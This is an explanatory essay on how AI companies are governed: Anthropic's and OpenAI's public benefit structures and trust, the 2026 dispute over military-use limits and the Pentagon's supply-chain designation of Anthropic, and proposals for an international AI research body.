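Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its shares to drop its public benefit altogether. Legislators then removed that requirement, so the ordinary majority for amending a certificate is now enough, unless the certificate requires a larger one.

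| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Unlisted public benefit corporation | Listed public benefit corporation |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Attorneys general, the charity's own directors, rarely a donor | Holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of shares worth $2 million |
| Size of that stake | Not applicable | About $17 billion at May 2026's valuation | About 22,500 shares at $88.91 each |
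| Directors' duty | Pursue the mission | Balance, but mission only on safety and security | Balance |
| Default rule for changing the purpose | The board, subject to the attorneys general | Board and majority of votes, subject to the 2025 commitments | Board and majority of votes |

At OpenAI Group, hardly anyone except the Foundation and very large investors such as Microsoft can afford to bring such a case. The Foundation can remove directors, so it doesn't need to sue them, and the investors seldom have a reason to object when the company puts profit ahead of its purpose.

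### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation requires it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Concerned about who would enforce this purpose, Anthropic created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which let them elect one of five directors at first and a majority later.

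The trustees choose their own successors, so investors cannot replace them directly. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust cannot veto those actions, but the notice gives it time to urge its directors to vote against them.

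Anthropic's trustees can choose and advise directors, but they cannot make directors follow their advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can therefore stop company decisions only indirectly, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, credits it with the power to do so.

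People have disputed for years how easily shareholders can get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but critics saw it as a way for shareholders to escape the trust's control. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* discusses this dispute, and one commenter there distinguishes governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that looks sound but fails in practice, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The trust would be ineffective by design if investors could switch it off.

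Someone then obtained the certificate from Delaware's public records and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The certificate set a voting threshold for modifying the trust, but the author was still worried. By October 2026 Anthropic had amended the certificate again, and loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. However, loops suspected that the override had survived in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An unpublished voting agreement might also have bound the trust's choice of directors.

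### What the November 2026 listing changed

Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to give its founders voting control. The founders got it through one Class F share, which belongs to a company they own together. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

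| | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors whom shareholders elect | Two by common stockholders, one by preferred investors | Three, by a vote that the founders control |
| Directors whom the trust elects | Four of seven | Three alone, and a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Founders' share of the general vote | Depended on the shares they owned | 50.1% |
| Stake needed to sue over the balance | 2%, or about $30 billion at the expected valuation | Shares worth $2 million |

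In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told investors that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. There is an important exception to this authority. The trust nominates the seventh director, whose vote may break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the founders are expected to control this committee. The trust therefore controls only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

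Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that someone else controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, although the nominating committee limits the trust. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

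In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Anthropic gives employees other than the founders a class of shares, Class E, that votes on a few specified matters. This formal say could make a sudden takeover harder. But OpenAI's experience suggests that employees would probably side with the founders in a dispute with the trust.

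Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' Class F share, and with it their control, lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The trust's share never expires. After the founders go, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then, but thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. Its current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

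Buying shares gave new investors almost no influence over Anthropic. Amazon and Google, two of the largest shareholders, and the seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the public offering all hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. But some of these shareholders also supply Anthropic's computers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that their contracts govern when financing arrives and what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. He has no evidence that any supplier has used these terms to influence the company. Still, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments to meet, which gives its directors a strong reason to care about revenue even though shareholders cannot vote them out.

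Listing made Anthropic's purpose far easier to litigate, a change that has attracted much less attention than the share classes. A pension fund, a charity or a moderately rich critic can now buy enough stock to sue, which was impossible when suing required owning 2 per cent of one of the world's most valuable companies. The directors would probably still win under Delaware's lenient standard, but if a case got past the first stage, they could be forced to explain under oath how they had weighed safety against profit.

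### Protection from shareholders, or from directors?

Twitter's sale is a good example for people who think these structures bind. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors practically had to accept Musk's 2022 offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect public debate. Anthropic's founders and trustees could turn down a similar offer, or delay a profitable model, with little fear of losing a lawsuit or their seats.

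The law lets directors put the public benefit ahead of profit but rarely makes them do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the benefit "becomes costly". She worries that people who sincerely believe their products are good for humanity may not ask how to measure that good. Gadinis also doubts how much the trust can do, because it cannot decide everyday matters. If it disagrees with the directors, it has to go through the trouble of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

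The view that directors remain free is more accurate for the purpose itself. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is at least as vague as "peaceful purposes", so a court would struggle to find that a particular product launch had violated it. Neither company has a military limit in its stated purpose or a duty to publish like CERN's.

Rights of appointment are easier to enforce than a broad mission, because a judge can easily see who chose a director. The attorneys general understood this, so they left the mission as broad as it was and bargained over who sits on which board and who can stop a release. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI survived the restructuring partly because these two officials had lawyers to defend it. The promise of open research had faded years earlier, when its defenders were outsiders who could complain but could not sue.

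Strong appointment rights can make it hard for an owner to remove directors whose decisions hurt it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. He called the arrangement ill-considered, though someone who wanted the mission to survive a change of owner might call it a success.

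Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there. An AI company could similarly license a model to a partner whose directors had made no promises. If the notice rule that loops described is still in force, Anthropic's trust would at least learn about a transfer of a sufficiently capable model before it happened. Whether Anthropic's directors could then stop the deal might depend on the seventh director.

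## Can an AI company keep military limits against its government?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all limited military use of their AI at some point, but none put the limit in its certificate of incorporation. They used acquisition terms, published principles, usage policies and contracts instead. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to put a lawful-use term in every AI contract it signs. All three companies had to respond within about four months, which makes them easier to compare than most of the older organisations.

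| Limit | Where the company put it | Who could drop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no military use of DeepMind's technology (reported) | Terms of the 2014 purchase | Google and DeepMind's founders | Google now sells DeepMind's models to armed forces |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | AI Principles, 2018 | Google's management | Management removed it in February 2025 |
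| OpenAI: no use for "military and warfare" | Usage policy | OpenAI's management | Management deleted it in January 2024 |
| OpenAI: limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Pentagon contract, February 2026 | OpenAI and the Pentagon together | Signed alongside a lawful-use term |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Usage policy that defence customers accepted by contract | Anthropic's management | Anthropic kept it and lost the Pentagon's business |

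### Google's employees won in 2018 and lost in 2026

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. Neither side published the terms. The founders were best placed to enforce them, but they now worked for Google. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, later tried and failed to get a separate legal structure for the laboratory.

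The 2018 limit came from employees. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons meant to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Later that year, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

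Hassabis and Manyika needed only a blog post to remove both prohibitions in 2025. Hassabis has since told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google has always weighed benefits against harms. The 2018 text did include such a test, but it also listed things Google would refuse to do whatever the benefits, and the 2025 revision removed that list.

Google can still turn down weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Such a review requires someone to describe the project to the reviewers. But under the lawful-use term Google accepted two months later, the Pentagon can put Gemini to a new use without telling the company. Google also agreed to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters at the government's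 request.

Employees had tried to prevent that agreement. In late February about 250 of them petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines" on military AI. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean then backed Anthropic in a court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google. Some Pentagon officials took the signatures to mean that Google might abandon another contract, which reportedly slowed the negotiations. In April more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Google still signed the agreement, and Turner resigned.

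A lot had changed since 2018. Maven was a single project that everyone at Google could read about, while the 2026 agreement covers classified uses that most employees will never hear of. Google had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing, and the protest was much smaller than in 2018 even though the company had grown.

Turner had guessed early on that the number of people involved would not matter much, because AI companies depend on a few people they cannot easily replace. He hoped that perhaps ten of them, or even Dean alone, would threaten to leave. Nobody did so publicly. The same threat worked at OpenAI in 2023, but the staff there wanted their chief executive reinstated. Employees can evidently enforce what they want, but whether that protects a military limit depends on how many of the hardest to replace would quit over it.

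### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that the company then dropped the broader ban on military use without announcing it, but kept a rule against developing weapons or harming people. A spokesperson said the company wanted clearer rules, and later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains the change better, because the old ban was already clear. But the ban may not have restrained much, since a year earlier OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would enforce it.

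OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also reproduces the agreement's main clauses, including some that the two sides added by 2 March. Most of the main clauses repeat rules that already bind the Pentagon.

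| Provision | Does it go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | No, this is the lawful-use term |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
| No high-stakes decisions that already need a human's approval | No |
| Testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment | No, it restates a Pentagon directive |
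| Compliance with the Constitution and surveillance statutes when handling private information | No |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Hardly |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought data (added) | Probably |
| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement (added) | Yes, but OpenAI summarises this and quotes no clause |
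| Cloud deployment only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Yes |

The weapons clause is much weaker than the red line it is supposed to protect. OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the clause rules this out only where the Pentagon's own rules already do. The Pentagon directive that the clause cites requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and senior officials can approve a system that selects targets by itself.

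OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". This would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. But among the published clauses, only the reference to the weapons directive has a date that identifies a version. The surveillance statutes are cited only with the years Congress passed them, and "Department policy" has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. Clauses that OpenAI did not publish may settle this.

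The added surveillance wording is the strongest part of the text. American law does not clearly stop agencies from buying location or browsing records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and the new clause forbids using them to deliberately track Americans. It also uses the binding phrase "shall not", which Google's contract lacks. However, it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it leaves out Americans whose messages the government picks up while watching foreigners. The ban also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon might read as allowing any lawful surveillance. That reading is hard to defend because the clause mentions purchased data, which is often lawful to buy.

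OpenAI relies on technical controls at least as much as on the contract's wording. It runs the model on cloud servers and keeps "full discretion" over the filters around it, which it says lets it check independently whether the Pentagon respects the red lines. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. A drone that has lost its radio link would, but a connected weapon could take its targets from a model in the cloud. The contract gives the Pentagon a right to all lawful uses, so it is unclear what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, the remedy OpenAI mentions is to end the contract.

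### Anthropic refused two uses and accepted most others

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, its AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. A clause like CERN's would have ruled out all of this work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

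Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So its broad founding purpose had some influence, or at least gave the company something to cite, although the limits themselves were in a policy.

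Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits on military use of Claude. The limits were "purely contractual", and once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other because they imply that the company is both a danger and essential.

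Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about doing business with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in force.

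### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her best evidence was the timing, since officials did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. The limits had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

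On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also rejected the company's free-speech claim, because the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

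The majority did not think Anthropic meant any harm, but the question under its reading of the statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about future versions, though Lin's order notes that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it.

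Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That could apply to OpenAI, which is arguably more exposed than Anthropic was because its filters can block requests while the Pentagon is using the model, a power Anthropic undisputedly lacked. The Pentagon has agreed to this for now, but a future defence secretary might object.

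Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who filed supporting briefs. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

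In the meantime, defence contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other government agencies can keep working with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

Neither court held that a company has a right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling makes it safer for a company to refuse in public, but it does not require the government to accept the limit.

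### Elected officials or vendors?

The government's main argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Missile makers do not choose targets either. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company".

A commander also has to know in advance that the software will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly during operations, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its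 limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to request them by phone in real time. If he is right, the offer was a bad one, because no army would want to ask a supplier's permission during a battle.

The Pentagon also said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic forbade. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that "operate without human involvement". If so, it would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limits. But it evidently would not accept a supplier having any say over the limits.

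Amodei replied that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer later argued that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since one company that declines a sale cannot stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. It would be less convincing if every leading AI company refused, because their limits would then bind the military in practice, even though no voter had approved them.

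Many employees doubted that "lawful" was much of a limit when the government judges its own conduct. Turner reminded colleagues that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people in attacks off the coast of Venezuela. He and Amodei also said that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse everyone's data at once. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin's court that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology.

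These replies work better as arguments for Congress to write the limits, which would satisfy the democratic objection and bind every supplier. They do not show that companies should make the rules. Until Congress acts, a company that objects to a lawful use has to refuse the sale or go along with it.

### Would a founding document have done better?

Google and OpenAI would have found it harder to drop their military limits if those limits had been in their certificates of incorporation. Management made the decision alone at both companies, and OpenAI did not announce the change. A certificate adds little protection where founders control most of the votes, as they do at Google's parent company and now at Anthropic, but a company cannot amend one in secret.

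A charter limit might help in negotiations too. A negotiator is harder to pressure into a concession if the certificate forbids it than if management could quickly change the policy. A limit that dates from a company's founding is also difficult to portray as a stunt against one administration, and it partly addresses Swingle's worry about new red lines.

The same rigidity could make things worse against a determined government, though. On the appeals court's reading, a company's reason for refusing is irrelevant, so a certificate would not protect it from a supply-chain designation, and being unable to compromise would make a designation more likely. A certificate also rests on state law, which a valid federal order would override, much as Bavaria's legislature overrode its universities. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether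 the Act could force a company to lift limits on an AI model.

Some limits are also unsuited to a founding document. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not reliable enough, and reliability may improve. A company can then update a policy, but a ban in a certificate could remain after the reason for it is gone. This is Hassabis's worry about drawing lines years in advance. A ban on mass surveillance would be better suited to a certificate, because the objection to it depends much less on the state of the technology.

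A company's limit binds a customer only if it is in a contract the customer has signed. To hold the Pentagon to that limit, the company also needs a way to notice a breach. OpenAI has the best means of noticing one but weak terms on weapons, while Anthropic had clear terms but could not see what happened on Pentagon systems.

Anthropic kept both limits and was still able to sell shares to the public in November. It helped that Lin suspended the measures before her within weeks and that officials still wanted Anthropic's product. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. But the Pentagon had signed lawful-use agreements with OpenAI and Google within about two months of Anthropic's refusal, so the limits had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do with AI than on what Anthropic would sell.

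## What a charter for an international AI body could secure

When one company refuses to let a customer use its AI for some purpose, the customer can buy from another. Some writers therefore want governments to develop the most advanced AI together, under a charter that every member has accepted. No such organisation exists yet. Governments have set up two UN bodies for AI and agreed on several sets of rules, but nearly all of these do not cover the military.

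### What governments have agreed so far

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses AI once a year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Its first meeting was due to open in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), notes in its preamble that the two bodies' activities are "limited to the non-military domain".

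Negotiators tightened the non-military limit during drafting. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" described only the scope of an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. By July, the fourth draft applied the term to the panel and the dialogue themselves.

The panel's first report covered seven subjects, including security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from AI, whether from the technology itself or from "malicious users". Under the resolution's wording, the panel can study how a criminal might use a model but not how an army might use it. A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*,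 covers military AI from design to decommissioning but leaves out civilian AI, so neither resolution fully covers a model sold to both hospitals and armies.

Two European instruments have similar gaps. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it when they are protecting national security, though they must still respect international law. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to civilians must still comply.

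Leaving military AI out of a body's remit does not prohibit it, so an exclusion of this kind is not a peaceful-purposes clause. CERN's convention forbids CERN to work for armies, so a military project there would breach it. The AI Act's exclusion instead exempts an army's AI system from rules that a hospital's must follow. That exclusion may have been the most that could be agreed, since governments rarely let outsiders regulate their armed forces.

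### Four proposals

In *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European laboratory with €30–35 billion for its first three years. It would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and develop applications that "enrich society". This mission does not exclude military work. The authors modelled the laboratory's research structure on ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, because it gives project leaders unusual freedom.

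The blueprint handles dual use by controlling access. Work on AI for cybersecurity, for example, could also produce tools for attack, so it would go into an upper security tier with in-house teams and very few outside partners. This would help keep the tools from thieves and rivals, but it would not stop a member government from using them for its own armed forces.

The laboratory's proposed legal form would also do little to protect its charter from change. It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research partnership, because a treaty like CERN's would take too long. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing Joint Undertaking, was running ten months after it was proposed. But EU governments create Joint Undertakings by regulations that they can amend by qualified majority, as they did in 2024 to give EuroHPC a role in AI. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the blueprint suggests as founders,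 would have no vote on such amendments.

Of the four proposals, only Brundage's "CERN for AI" includes civilian use in its definition, but it would still depend on security agencies. Brundage wants the strongest possible protection against theft before the project builds its most capable models, and he suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test its defences. He sees a "fine line" between such help and capture by the national security state. A charter could make that line clearer by letting the agency attack the project's systems in tests but barring it from using the models.

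Forethought prefers Intelsat as a precedent because Intelsat was a commercial system with strategic value. The project Forethought proposes would aim to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI, though the draft treaty does not bar military work. But members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries "in good standing". To be in good standing, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission. This promise resembles the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful", except that countries lose the protection if they refuse the terms.

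The fourth project already exists on a much smaller scale. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a "virtual institute" that launched in November 2025 and was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to era.gv.at's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* reported that its core is €107 million of research grants. That is less than half a per cent of what Petropoulos and colleagues want. In October 2026 RAISE opened an online hub (EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026)) and invited outside organisations to contribute models, data and computing time. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

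The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to become the research hub of its larger laboratory. The centre's *Response to the call for evidence* recommends making RAISE independent of the European Commission and giving tiered access to research with dual-use implications.

RAISE is limited to civilian work because much of its money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, whose current rules require an exclusive focus on civil applications. That programme ends in 2027. Eunews (2026) reported that in June 2026 EU governments agreed a position on the next one that would admit dual-use research and some defence-related innovation. The European University Association (EUA) says the governments have made "dual-use by design" a general principle, and it fears for the programme's civil character. The European Parliament still has to negotiate the final text. RAISE could therefore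 lose its civilian limit through a budget law, without anyone voting on RAISE itself.

| Proposal | Purpose | Military use | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and useful applications | No ban, but tighter security for dual-use work | Models open at first, then more closed as risks grow |
| Brundage | Safe AI beyond human level, for everyone's benefit | Civilian, though he might admit defensive work | An open project with secret weights for its strongest models |
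| Forethought | AGI that benefits humanity | No ban, but a promise to respect cooperating countries' sovereignty | Members vote on releasing weights |
| RAISE | AI for science and the science of AI | Civil only, under current EU funding rules | Common principles for open science, still in preparation |

Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, complain that the European Commission is "playing with words" when it compares its AI initiatives to CERN. They list six reasons for CERN's success, including a binding treaty, purely public funding and independence from any one government, but they leave out its ban on military work and its duty to publish. They may be right that CERN would have done equally good physics without these two rules. But anyone who cites CERN to reassure other countries about military AI needs both rules.

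### Four kinds of openness

Founders who copied CERN's duty to publish would have to decide whether a trained model's weights count as a "result" of research. If they do, the body would have to release its best model. Brundage, Petropoulos and colleagues, and Forethought all want to keep at least the most dangerous weights secure. An AI charter therefore needs separate rules for different kinds of openness.

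| What the body could open | Examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Papers and training methods | Rivals can build similar models sooner |
| Decisions | Votes, contracts, rules on who may change a model's behaviour | Mostly political embarrassment |
| Safety findings | Test results, accidents, known weaknesses | Attackers can use a weakness until someone fixes it |
| Weights | A complete copy of the model | Anyone can run it, and nobody can recall it |

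Brundage argues that keeping the model weights secret protects the project, but hiding the project does not. Outside experts could not criticise a secret security design, and other governments might mistake the work for an attempt to race ahead of them. He would therefore publish the rules on who can alter a model's goals and debate in public how much risk is acceptable. He would also let outside scientists study the strongest models on site or through special connections, without giving them copies.

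The science is harder to share openly. Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the training methods among teams so that one leaker could not reveal them all. He admits that dividing it too much could make outsiders distrust the project, and that the project might have to rely on its advantage in computing power instead.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release its model weights freely at first, license them to approved companies once free release became too dangerous, and eventually run the riskiest models only on its own computers. These steps are a sensible response to risk, but OpenAI's history suggests that an institution can also become more closed for commercial reasons. A charter could require the body to publish a specific reason, with an expiry date, each time it withheld something. Their blueprint already treats hiding information without a clear security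 reason as possible grounds for ending a research programme.

The laboratory would also disclose what its models can do, including models still in training. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that public bodies often account for every small expense but leave their largest strategic choices unexplained. Open decisions matter more to a purpose clause than open science does, because outsiders can object to a new interpretation only if they know about it. Publishing votes and contracts would also not help anyone build a weapon.

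RAISE's working-group programme, *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, focuses on reproducible research and accessible data. That focus suits a grant scheme for scientists, but a body that trained frontier models would also need rules on the other three kinds.

### Who could undo a peace clause under Forethought's rules?

Forethought's draft treaty specifies votes in enough detail to work out who could change a peaceful-use clause if the founders added one. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that invest would get no votes.

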